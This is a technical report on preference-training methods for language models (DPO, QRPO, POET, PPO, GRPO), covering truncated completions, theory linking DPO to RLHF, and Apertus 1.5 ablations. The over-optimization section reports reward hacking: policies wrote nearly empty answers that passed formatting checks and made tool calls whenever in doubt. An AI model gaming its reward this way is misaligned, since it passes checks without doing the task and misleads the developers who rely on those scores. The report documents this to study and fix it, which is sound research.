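Suppose the reference model wrote the data, and its answers have a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise after opening A, but always 0.6 after opening B. With beta at 0.1, the value under the optimal policy is 0.93 for A and 0.6 for B, so that policy favors A. But under the Bradley-Terry model, answers that start with A win only about 48% of comparisons with answers that start with B. If the program cuts everything after the openings, DPO multiplies the odds of A relative to B by about 0.4, while full-length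 training with enough data would multiply them by about 27.

B is the better choice, however, if the policy continues to finish its answers as the reference model does, because B then gives an average reward of 0.6 and A gives 0.5. Truncated DPO therefore trains the policy to choose openings that suit the existing endings. How much reward this loses depends on how much the endings could have improved.

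### Why QRPO suffers differently

QRPO compares a completion's log-ratio with a fixed target, so it retains errors that would cancel between two completions in DPO. The calculation below, which is also this report's own, assumes that the reference model wrote the training completions, the judge scored them whole, and the program then cut them.

Take a prefix that gives no information about the reward, such as "Sure, here is an answer." Its completions have quantile rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. With beta at 0.1, their targets range from -7.70 to +2.30. Since all of these completions now consist of the same prefix, the squared loss is lowest when the prefix's log-ratio equals the average target:

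$$\frac{0.5}{0.1} - 7.70 = -2.70$$

The correct log-ratio for this opening is 0. The value after the opening is the same as before the first word, so the optimal policy uses the opening exactly as often as the reference model does. QRPO instead lowers the opening's probability to one fifteenth of the reference model's.

The error arises because the correct value averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm, whereas the squared loss averages the targets directly. The direct average can never be higher. It is equal only if the prefix already determines the rank:

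| What the prefix reveals about the rank | Average target | Correct log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -2.70 | 0 |
| It is in the bottom half | -5.20 | -4.31 |
| It is in the top half | -0.20 | +0.69 |
| It is exactly 0.9 | +1.30 | +1.30 |

In the third row, the optimal policy would produce the opening twice as often as the reference model, but truncated QRPO makes it slightly less probable. Earlier cuts generally cause larger errors because shorter prefixes contain less information about the whole completion.

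The policy cannot lower the probability of every possible opening by this much, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. If no opening helps predict the reward and the policy reaches the average target for every opening in the data, those openings together keep only 7% of their probability. The other 93% has to go to openings that are not in the data.

A smaller beta makes the problem much worse. For an uninformative prefix, the average target is about -45 at a beta of 0.01 and -161 at 0.003. Since the best QRPO chat models were trained with betas of 0.003 or less, settings that work well on whole completions could be harmful on ones that are cut short.

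DPO does not have this downward bias. If two prefixes give no information about the reward, each wins half of the comparisons, so the best margin is 0, which is correct. When a chosen and a rejected completion are identical up to the cut, the pair gives DPO no gradient, but QRPO still trains on both. With quantile rewards of 1 and 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, QRPO moves the log-ratio of their shared prefix toward -0.20, halfway between the two targets.

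### When cutting on purpose works

In two studies, training on shortened completions worked as well as training on whole ones, or better. Qi and colleagues kept only the first part of each completion, using the same percentage of its length for chosen and rejected completions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork preference dataset and had GPT-4o judge the results on AlpacaEval 2.

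Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a method called POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They also tested percentage cuts, both on the original pairs and on pairs that POET had already made equal in length. These tests used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a different AI judge, so only scores within a row are comparable:

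| Length-corrected score after DPO | 100% kept | 75% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, percentage cut | 24.9 | | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, percentage cut | 12.9 | 16.2 | 17.2 | | | 14.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, equal length first | 24.7 | 26.7 | 24.9 | | | 23.5 |

In the first row, keeping 40% or 50% of each response made no measurable difference. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The model scored 21.5 before DPO, and training on full responses added only 3.4 points. Keeping only a quarter of each response eliminated that gain.

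Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal distinguishing good responses from bad ones often lies in the early tokens. One of their examples asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Both responses give the answer in the first sentence and then explain it, so a reader can tell which is right without the explanation. If the reasoning had come first and the answer last, cutting the responses after the first sentence would have removed the difference between them.

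Their other experiments partly support this conclusion. For two datasets, reward models trained on half of each response scored about as well on the RewardBench test as those trained on whole responses, and for a third they scored better. With responses written by people, the score was 70.6 for half of each response and 70.1 for all of it. But the overall scores average out large changes in opposite directions. On the Skywork data, cutting responses to 40% of their length lowered the chat score from 81 to 70 and raised the reasoning score from 70 to 81. There is no obvious reason for a model to judge reasoning better after reading less of it, so some of these differences may come from chance or from peculiarities of the datasets.

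Qi and colleagues also generated answers by using a DPO model for the first tokens and the reference model for the rest. At the same KL divergence, these answers had higher rewards than answers generated by mixing the two models at every token. This shows that a DPO model differs most from its reference model in the first tokens, but it doesn't show where good answers differ from bad ones. They warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

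The gains from POET are larger. With DPO, the length-corrected score rose from 12.9 to 24.7 for Mistral and from 16.9 to 28.4 for a base version of Llama 3. Models that were already instruction-tuned improved less, from 65.9 to 70.4 for Llama 3 and from 78.4 to 79.7 for Gemma 2. Their uncorrected win rates fell by about four to five points, and their answers became shorter.

Much of this improvement probably comes from removing length bias. POET applied to DPO gives the same loss as LD-DPO with its weight for the extra tokens set to zero. In the table, cutting completions by a percentage adds at most 4.3 points for Mistral, while cutting them to equal lengths adds 11.8 without any further cut. Xiao and colleagues also tested SamPO, which limits length bias by computing the reward from a random subset of tokens, without favoring early ones. DPO with SamPO reached 22.4, most of the way to POET's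 24.7. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight, reached only 15.1.

Length bias does not explain all of POET's gains. SimPO already divides by length, and SamPO did not improve it, but POET raised SimPO's score for Mistral from 20.0 to 24.2. POET also made Mistral safer after DPO on pairs in which the safer response was the chosen one. Mistral gave safe answers to 45.2% of harmful requests when trained on whole responses and 82.1% when trained with POET. A response that refuses usually does so in its first few words, so the opening carries most of the information in this task.

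### Do the labels survive the cut?

Xiao and colleagues give a theorem similar to the derivation above. If the comparison between two prefixes includes the value of each prefix at the cut, training on prefixes has the same optimal policy as training on whole responses. The theorem does not cover POET in practice, because these values are unknown and POET uses the labels of the whole responses instead.

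To justify this, Xiao and colleagues estimated how the quality of a prefix changes as it gets longer. They truncated 1,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback at different points, had two models complete each prefix several times, and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality between chosen and rejected prefixes appeared early and grew ever more slowly. On average, the later parts of these responses added little beyond what one would expect from the beginning. But an average over many pairs can hide pairs in which the ending reversed the ranking.

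The POET paper also measured how often the original ranking still held after a model finished the shortened response. The ranking survived in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. In a comparison of three SimPO setups for Llama 3, POET lowered the score by 2.8 points in the setup where 93.8% of rankings survived. It raised the score by 2.0 and 2.9 points in the setups where 98.5% and 98.9% survived. But the survival rate does not reliably predict POET's effect across models. Mistral on UltraFeedback had the lowest survival rate, 91.4%, and the largest gain from using POET with DPO.

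Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that POET may not suit tasks whose outcome depends on the end of the text, such as mathematics problems with a final answer. Using POET instead of ordinary DPO raised Mistral's benchmark score on school mathematics from 29.3 to 30.3 but lowered the base Llama model's from 53.6 to 51.1. The training data in both cases were general instructions, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of truncating solutions to mathematics problems.

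### A fixed limit is a different cut

Neither study tests what happens when a fixed limit accidentally cuts some of the data. A percentage cut shortens every response in the same proportion, and POET makes both responses in a pair equally long. A limit of 1,024 tokens cuts only responses that are long or have long prompts. The damage therefore falls mainly on tasks such as coding, long documents and conversations with many turns. The dataset also ends up with a mix of log-ratios for finished answers and log-ratios for prefixes.

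A fixed limit can have the same benefit as POET. If two answers to the same prompt have 1,400 and 1,500 tokens, a limit that leaves room for 900 makes them equally long. If the lengths are 600 and 1,500, the same limit reduces the difference from 900 tokens to 300. A developer might therefore see better benchmark scores after accidental truncation and not notice that the policy has learned nothing about how to end a long answer.

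D²PO is the closest to a fixed limit in these experiments, because its weights depend on a token's position. With the recommended setting, each token counts 2% less than the one before it, so tokens beyond position 200 have a weight below 0.02. This weighting improved DPO's score by 2.2 points but lowered SimPO's from 20.0 to 12.5. The comparison with a fixed limit is only indirect, because the weights fade gradually and affect short answers too. A direct test would train on the same dataset twice, once with a limit that cuts a known share of the completions and once with no limit, and report results separately for tasks that need long answers.

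### Avoiding the cut

The simplest precaution is to count how many sequences exceed the length limit before training starts. If only a few do, dropping them does little harm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label depends only on the two texts, so selecting pairs by length does not bias the labels of the remaining pairs. However, the data then lacks long answers, so the loss does not directly control how the policy writes them.

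If either completion in a DPO pair is too long, a developer has to drop both, whereas in QRPO they can drop one and keep the other. The scores of long reference completions should stay in the sample QRPO uses for ranking, because if long answers tend to score well, leaving them out would raise the ranks of all the others.

Keeping a slightly shortened answer may be better than dropping it when the missing part is predictable, such as a closing offer of further help. This is safer in DPO than in QRPO, where even slight uncertainty about the rank lowers the average target. Correcting the QRPO target would require estimating the value of each prefix by sampling and scoring many continuations from every cut.

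Raising the limit avoids these choices but takes more memory. At 4,096 tokens per sequence instead of 1,024, the logits of the earlier eight-pair batch would take 33.6 GB instead of 8.4 GB. Training on two pairs at a time brings this back to 8.4 GB. The program can add up the gradients of four such batches before each update, which gives the same result as one batch of eight pairs because the DPO loss is an average over pairs.

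Hugging Face's trainer has several other ways to save memory. It can join the sequences of a batch end to end instead of padding them. If one sequence has 4,000 tokens and fifteen have 300 each, padding produces 64,000 positions, of which only 8,500 contain text. Joining sequences this way requires FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention. The trainer can also move intermediate results to the computer's main memory, and by default it recomputes some of them instead of storing them. Hugging Face says that Liger Kernel saves enough memory for sequences up to four times as long. Setting the maximum length to "None" turns truncation off.

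### Capped completions in reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO also need a length limit, because a policy may otherwise keep writing indefinitely. Unlike truncation in an offline dataset, this limit cuts completions off before they are scored, so the reward can be based on the same text whose probability the update changes. The developer then has to decide what reward to give an unfinished answer.

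The program can score the fragment as it stands, subtract a penalty, or mask the fragment so that it has no effect on the update. Suppose GRPO generates eight solutions to a problem. Five are correct and have a reward of 1, one is wrong and has a reward of 0, and two reach the limit without giving an answer. These are the differences from the group average that GRPO would use:

| Treatment of unfinished solutions | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
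|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as 0 | +0.38 | -0.63 | -0.63 |
| Scored as -1 | +0.63 | -0.38 | -1.38 |
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.17 | -0.83 | No update |

Scoring a fragment as 0 treats a sound but long solution like a wrong one, and penalizing it treats it as worse. Both teach the policy to finish within the limit, possibly by reasoning less. Masking fragments out of the loss avoids this, but then a policy that runs on to the limit whenever it is unsure avoids the negative update for a wrong answer. Scoring fragments with a reward model poses a further problem, because most reward models were trained on finished answers.

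DPO and QRPO can also treat fragments consistently if the developer generates the data under a length limit and has the judge score only the text produced within it. Each completion then ends either with the end-of-sequence token or at the limit, and its log-probability and score refer to the same outcome. In QRPO, the reference completions need the same limit so that their ranks are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. The targets are then correct for a model that must answer within that limit, but not for one that users will allow to write more.

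## How DPO and QRPO compare with reinforcement learning on a reward model

A developer with a good reward model can use its scores with PPO, GRPO, DPO or QRPO. Matrenok and colleagues call PPO and GRPO "policy improvement" methods because each step is meant to make the current policy somewhat better. They call DPO and QRPO "policy fitting" methods because they fit the policy to the exact solution. The table shows DPO and QRPO in their usual offline form.

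| | DPO | QRPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Preference pairs | Prompts with scored completions | Prompts | Prompts |
| Reward model | None | Yes, or another scorer | Yes, or another scorer | Yes, or another scorer |
| Sampling | None | Reference completions, before training | New completions throughout training | A group of new completions per prompt, throughout training |
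| What sets a completion's weight | How strongly the implicit reward favors the rejected completion | Distance between beta times the log-ratio and its target | Reward compared with the critic's estimate, token by token | Reward compared with the group's average |
| Forward passes per completion | 4 | 4, plus the reference samples | About 9 | About 6 |

In the last row, a gradient step again counts as three forward passes, and all networks are assumed to be the same size. Generating an answer counts as one pass, although it takes far longer in practice. GRPO also needs several answers to each prompt. With eight answers, it requires about 48 passes per prompt, compared with eight for a DPO pair.

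### Following a score and fitting a target

A policy's average reward on a prompt is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$ over all completions. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of this sum is an average over the policy's own completions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(r(x, y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

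The program samples some completions, multiplies the gradient of each completion's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline $b$, and averages the results. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the completion, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the policy's own completions. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. PPO gets its baseline from the critic, and GRPO gets its baseline from the group.

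Suppose GRPO samples four answers with rewards of 5, 4, 4 and 3. The average is 4, so the weights are +1, 0, 0 and -1. (The original version of GRPO also divides them by the group's standard deviation.) If the average later rises to 6, a new answer with a reward of 5 gets a weight of -1, because GRPO compares each answer with others from the current policy. QRPO compares each answer with the reference model's answers instead, so the answer's target stays fixed.

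Adding the KL penalty changes the weight in the policy gradient to $r(x, y) - \beta\rho(y) - b$, where $\rho$ is the log-ratio. A gradient step on the QRPO loss multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by

$$2\beta\,\big(R_q(x, y) - \beta\rho(y) - \beta \log Z_q\big)$$

This is the same expression, apart from the factor $2\beta$, with the quantile reward as the reward and $\beta \log Z_q$ as the baseline. If QRPO trains on new completions from the current policy, its average step therefore points in the same direction as a plain policy gradient on the quantile reward.

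On stored completions, the baseline $b$ no longer averages out. The weight reaches zero when $\beta\rho(y) = r(x, y) - b$, which holds for the optimal policy only if $b = \beta \log Z(x)$. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the partition function $Z(x)$ because it samples from the policy, but QRPO can train on completions from any source, so it needs the exact value.

DPO has a looser link to the policy gradient. In online DPO, the current policy writes the completions during training, a judge picks a better and a worse one for each prompt, and the policy is trained on the pair with the DPO loss. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that online DPO with a particular way of sampling pairs approximately follows the gradient of the RLHF objective. The approximation can become poor when rewards are large. In their tests with GPT-2-large,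 RLHF gained a clear advantage as they scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4.

### When DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum

DPO and RLHF both recover the best policy if four conditions hold:

- The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The data cover the completions that the policy might write.
- The policy network can represent the optimal policy, and the reward model can represent the true reward.
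- There is enough data, and training finds the optimum.

RLHF and direct training on the pairs can agree under weaker conditions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward model and a policy that can express the same set of reward functions, the policy through its log-probabilities. It proves that fitting the reward model and then computing its best policy has the same solutions as training the policy directly on the pairs, however few pairs there are. With a reference model, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the optimum.

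When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF still give the same result if the best-fitting rewards are finite, so switching from one to the other does not help.

**Coverage.** Suppose the reference model gives completions A and B 45% each and C 10%. The preference data contain only comparisons of A with B, and A wins 73% of them. With beta at 1, any policy that makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives A 2.7%, B 1% and C 96.3%. RLHF has no data on C either, but its reward model still assigns C a score, and the KL penalty also applies to C. If that score is between those of A and B, the optimal policy gives C between 6% and 14%. If the reward model mistakenly scores C four points above A, the optimal policy gives C 90%.

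This does not contradict the theorem, because a reward model can give C any score and still fit the data. The two methods have the same set of solutions, but training may select different ones. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Song and others that DPO and IPO need broader data than online RLHF, because without it they cannot effectively keep the policy close to the reference model.

**The policy class.** In the next example, three single-token completions each start with probability one third, beta is 1, and the policy has one adjustable parameter. All three pairs of completions appear equally often in the data.

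| Completion | Reward | Change in logit per unit of the parameter | After DPO | After RLHF with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1 | 46% | Almost 100% |
| B | 0 | -2 | 19% | Almost 0% |
| C | -5 | 0 | 35% | Almost 0% |

Raising the parameter favors A over both alternatives, but it also favors C over B, even though B is better. DPO has to fit all three comparisons, so its solution is a compromise that makes C, the worst completion, slightly more likely than it was before training. RLHF raises the parameter much further, because the order of B and C hardly affects the average reward once the policy nearly always writes A.

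Shi and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward model is perfect but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO can do worse. The best policy here is the one with the highest average true reward minus the KL penalty. Online DPO would solve the example above, because B soon disappears from the sampled pairs, but Shi and colleagues construct another case in which online sampling does not help.

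If the reward model is the limited network, DPO has the advantage, because it can still recover the optimal policy from the preferences, while RLHF optimizes a distorted reward. When both networks are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. In other cases, either RLHF or DPO can perform better.

For language models, Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be more limited than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score finished answers, but a DPO policy has to learn the value of every prefix, which also depends on how the reference model might continue it. They say this is why developers can often use a small reward model but not a small policy.

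Experiments on these cases used GPT-2-large and a dataset of safety preferences. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers weakened the policy, and training only the reward model's last layers weakened the reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, probably because this reward model was too weak. The results fit the theory, but they come from one small model.

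With limited data, DPO can learn a less accurate reward than a separate reward model, even if both networks could represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token completions whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token. The value of that token also depends on what the reference model would write next, so the DPO policy may need all $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a reward model's can shrink as $k \log d / n$.

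The advantage may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that $k$ is 4.2% to 7.5% of $d$ in a real reward model. With 4,096 features, $k \log d$ is then only 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than $d$, and the comparison ignores unknown constants. The faster rate also requires limiting the reward to $k$ features, which takes a lot of computation. The efficient alternative is guaranteed an error of at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. At the sample sizes for which Shi and colleagues prove DPO's limit, this guarantee is no better than $d/n$.

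Incomplete optimization can worsen the results of either approach. In the 2023 film review experiment, DPO beat even the version of PPO that used the true reward, so PPO must have stopped short of the optimum. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's better results to PPO's weak reward model, but that can't explain why DPO beat the version with the true reward.

### The same loss with new samples

Most comparisons of DPO with PPO or GRPO change both the loss and the source of the completions. Swamy and colleagues avoided this by using the DPO loss throughout. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, offline on pairs with human labels and online on the model's own summaries. For the online runs, they first trained a reward model on the same human-labeled pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy then generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored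 highest and lowest formed the new pair. They kept the hyperparameters and the number of gradient steps the same as in the offline runs.

Online training produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o over three training runs per method. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

This is puzzling, because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling adds no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

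- More samples might make the optimization easier. But when they added prompts and nearly tripled the online data, the win rate hardly changed.
- Online methods might keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both sets of runs used the same regularizer. According to earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap either.
- A reward model might make better use of varied data. To test this, they built a dataset only from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training still improved the policy that had been through offline DPO.

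The last experiment also helps separate the effect of new samples from the effect of training on the model's own text. When the offline pairs already came from the fine-tuned model, a first round of online DPO did about as well as offline DPO. In the main experiment, the human-labeled summaries came from a variety of policies, so part of the advantage of online training there probably came from switching to the model's own text. The gain from a second round, which used samples from the improved policy, is better evidence that new samples help.

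Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. RLHF first learns a simple reward and then searches only among policies that are optimal for such rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward.

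Experiments on summarization gave some support for the hypothesis. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. The paper describes its hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

### How accurate DPO's implicit reward is

If rewards are easier to learn than policies, a separate reward model should predict preferences better than DPO's implicit reward does. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward trained on the same data from the same starting model:

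1. An ordinary reward model, which reads the whole answer and outputs one number.
2. The sum of a policy's token log-probabilities, with no reference model.
3. DPO's implicit reward.

Building the reward from token log-probabilities reduced accuracy on held-out pairs, and measuring it against a reference model reduced accuracy further. The three rewards ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of $N$ new summaries, as $N$ grew.

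Other studies have found similar results. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-2-large learned preferences better when trained as an ordinary reward model than when trained with DPO as they reduced the dataset from 9,000 pairs toward 1,000. They cite a 2026 paper by Razin and others that found DPO worse at learning the reward with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and others in which DPO's implicit reward generalized less well to unfamiliar text.

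This matters for the policy as well as for ranking answers, because errors in a DPO policy's implicit reward are errors in the policy itself. The implicit reward can still help select among answers. Swamy and colleagues raised the win rate by sampling several summaries from a DPO policy and keeping the one with the highest implicit reward, although selecting with an ordinary reward model worked much better.

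QRPO partly avoids this problem because it takes its scores from a reward model or another judge instead of inferring them from pairs. But its policy still has to learn the prefix values that those scores imply.

### Comparisons between complete methods

Two studies from 2024, one led by Shusheng Xu and the other by Hamish Ivison, challenged the early impression that DPO was at least as good as PPO. According to Shi and colleagues, Xu's group tested Llama models on safety and coding tasks and found RLHF stronger than DPO when the reward signal was perfect. Ivison's group used Tülu 2 models and found that RLHF with a good reward model could beat DPO. Both findings fit the theory, since a good reward model removes the main weakness of RLHF.

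More recent comparisons show smaller or less consistent differences. In the T-Tech experiments described earlier, Tsymboi and colleagues raised GRPO's score on the Russian Arena-Hard benchmark from below DPO's to above it just by strengthening the KL penalty.

On the company's own benchmark, DPO scored 57.4, GRPO with only a length penalty scored 59.1, and GRPO with both a length penalty and the stronger KL penalty scored 58.3. The comparison is biased toward GRPO because the DPO runs had no length penalty in the loss.

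Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three models that had already been through instruction tuning. They trained with LoRA on versions of UltraFeedback and scored the results on MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades answers on a ten-point scale:

| Model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
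| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.37 | 7.35 |

These results are too noisy to rank the three methods from. None of the methods changed a score by more than 0.15, and each score is an average over 80 answers. If individual grades vary by two or three points, the standard error of each score is 0.2 to 0.3.

The models did differ internally. Sinha and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen completions from rejected ones using a model's hidden states. With Llama and Qwen, DPO made the two kinds of completion harder to separate. Overall, GRPO made them easier to separate, and PPO left them about as separable as before.

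None of these comparisons includes QRPO. Matrenok and colleagues present it as a way to use absolute rewards with less computation than PPO or GRPO, but their main experiments include neither method, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, a developer loses by choosing QRPO over reinforcement learning.

An experiment to isolate the effect of the loss would have to train online DPO, QRPO and GRPO on completions sampled the same way, with the same scores and a similar amount of tuning. Based on their formulas, QRPO and a plain policy gradient on the quantile reward should differ only slightly, because their average steps have the same direction. Online DPO might differ more, because it usually trains on only two completions per prompt and ignores how far apart their scores are.

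### Over-optimization

Any method that trains on imperfect scores can make the scores rise while the answers get worse. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average, with error accounting for the other two. If large errors are more common than large differences in quality, the highest scores may be almost entirely error.

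Reinforcement learning actively finds such errors, because it samples new text and reinforces whatever scores well. The extra questions that T-Tech's policy posed and answered, described earlier, are one example. Tsymboi and colleagues saw different failures with their other two rewards:

- With a program that checked formatting instructions, it wrote nearly empty answers that passed the checks.
- With a reward for exactly matching the correct tool call, it learned to make a call whenever it was in doubt.

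Each failure needed a different fix. For the general reward model, they raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 in addition to penalizing length, because otherwise the reward kept rising while benchmark results stagnated. For the formatting task, they penalized answers that a reward model scored below its average score for a teacher model's answers. For tool use, they added training examples in which no tool was relevant.

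Offline DPO doesn't score new text during training, so it cannot search for a reward model's errors. It can still learn errors already in the labels, such as a preference for length, and it can raise the probability of unscored text. A developer who watches only the DPO loss would miss a decline like the one in the dialogue runs by Park and colleagues, because the loss does not depend on the text the policy generates.

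QRPO limits the reward for extreme scores. A completion that beats every reference completion has a rank of 1, whether its score is slightly higher or far higher because of a scoring error. But this limit is much weaker at the small values of beta that gave the best chat results, and in online training QRPO could exploit a faulty scorer as other methods do.

### Apertus 1.5

The Apertus project offers the largest recent comparison of offline and online DPO. The first Apertus models were trained with QRPO, but Apertus 1.5 uses DPO, after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For the DPO stage, Xu and colleagues used only online DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, and offline then online DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model.

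For the offline data, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt. A large Qwen3 model scored the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. This produced about 246,000 pairs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. The judge had itself written 21.6% of the chosen answers, so it may have favored its own style.

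In online DPO, the current policy generated 12 answers per prompt when training the smaller model and eight when training the larger one. A smaller, newer Qwen model scored the answers for helpfulness only, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers again formed the pair. The final online run for the 70B model took less than 12 hours but used 144 computing nodes, 16 of them for the judge.

**Ablations at 8B.** In one set of tests, the team compared four ways of using DPO from the same intermediate checkpoint. The scores are averages over the benchmarks used during development and over a separate held-out set:

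| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs mixed | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO did better than offline DPO, and combining the two did better still. When the team repeated the test on the final fine-tuned checkpoints, online DPO alone matched the combination, so they chose the simpler method.

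The difference between the offline and online rows reflects more than the effect of new samples, because the offline runs used a length-normalized loss, a different learning rate and a different judge. Swamy and colleagues took their online labels from a reward model trained on the offline data. Here the online labels came from a separate judge, so online training also added new information about which answers were good.

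An earlier set of runs gives a more informative comparison, because a software error made the program sample the "online" completions from the initial policy throughout training instead of from the current one. These runs still reached an average of 56.1, compared with 55.4 for offline DPO and 51.7 before DPO. This is weak evidence that the model's own completions with new labels can beat the offline data even without updating the policy that generates them, since the gap is only 0.7 points and the losses and settings differed here too.

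Online DPO alone did not work well for the 70B model. Xu and colleagues report that it led to "qualitatively short and brittle responses". When they first applied the 8B model's settings to the first-generation fine-tuned 70B model, the average answer shrank from 280 tokens to 160, the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3, and the mathematics score fell from 27.2 to 20.7. The overall average still rose from 46.3 to 47.6. A lower learning rate and a larger beta prevented the drop in coding and raised the overall average to about 49.

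With Apertus 1.5, the problem had begun before DPO. The reinforcement learning stage had already shortened the 70B model's answers from 367 tokens to 253. The team then compared three DPO variants from that checkpoint:

| | Before DPO | Offline | Online | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
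| Mean answer length, tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |
| Degenerate answers | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Offline DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers and had the best overall average, mostly because of its gain on chat. Some of that gain may reflect the AI judges' preference for longer answers. Instruction following got worse, and one answer in ten was still degenerate. Online DPO hardly changed the length but removed most of the degenerate answers.

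These results suggest that training on a policy's own samples is limited by what the policy already writes. If it rarely writes long answers, few of its pairs will contain one, and DPO will have little to learn from. Completions from other models can supply the long answers. The training sequence chosen for the 70B model uses both sources, first offline DPO to restore the length and then online DPO.

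**Results of the final models.** Preference training raised the average score on the development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% at 8B and from 55.3% to 61.2% at 70B. These are the changes in points for some of the skills:

| Skill | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +8.7 | +25.9 |
| Tool use | +13.1 | +12.5 |
| Knowledge | +13.0 | +2.3 |
| Mathematics | +4.1 | +4.8 |
| Safety | +3.9 | +5.4 |

Degenerate answers fell from 1.7% to 0.6% at 8B and from 10.6% to 3.3% at 70B. The models also improved by 4.2 and 6.6 points when they wrote out their reasoning first, although no DPO stage had trained them in that mode. DPO can therefore still add a good deal after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The team reported no GRPO run with the same judge among its preference-training ablations, so we can't tell how GRPO would have done.

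**An indirect comparison with QRPO.** The team tuned offline DPO on the fine-tuned 8B model of the first generation, the same model from which the earlier QRPO training had started. Both results appear in the ablation tables:

| | Average of 16 benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.8 | 60.1 | 5.1 |
| Released model, trained with QRPO | 51.0 | 68.4 | 12.9 |
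| Best standard DPO run | 51.9 | 58.0 | 37.7 |
| Best length-normalized DPO run | 53.4 | 64.1 | 30.2 |

DPO has the higher average and does much better on AlpacaEval, while the QRPO model follows explicit instructions better. These differences may have little to do with the loss functions. The DPO runs used a newer preference dataset, and the table shows the best of many configurations, selected on these same benchmarks. The QRPO model had also learned from a charter of values that was not part of the DPO data. A fair test would use both methods to train on the same scored completions. The first Apertus team did this but did not publish the scores.
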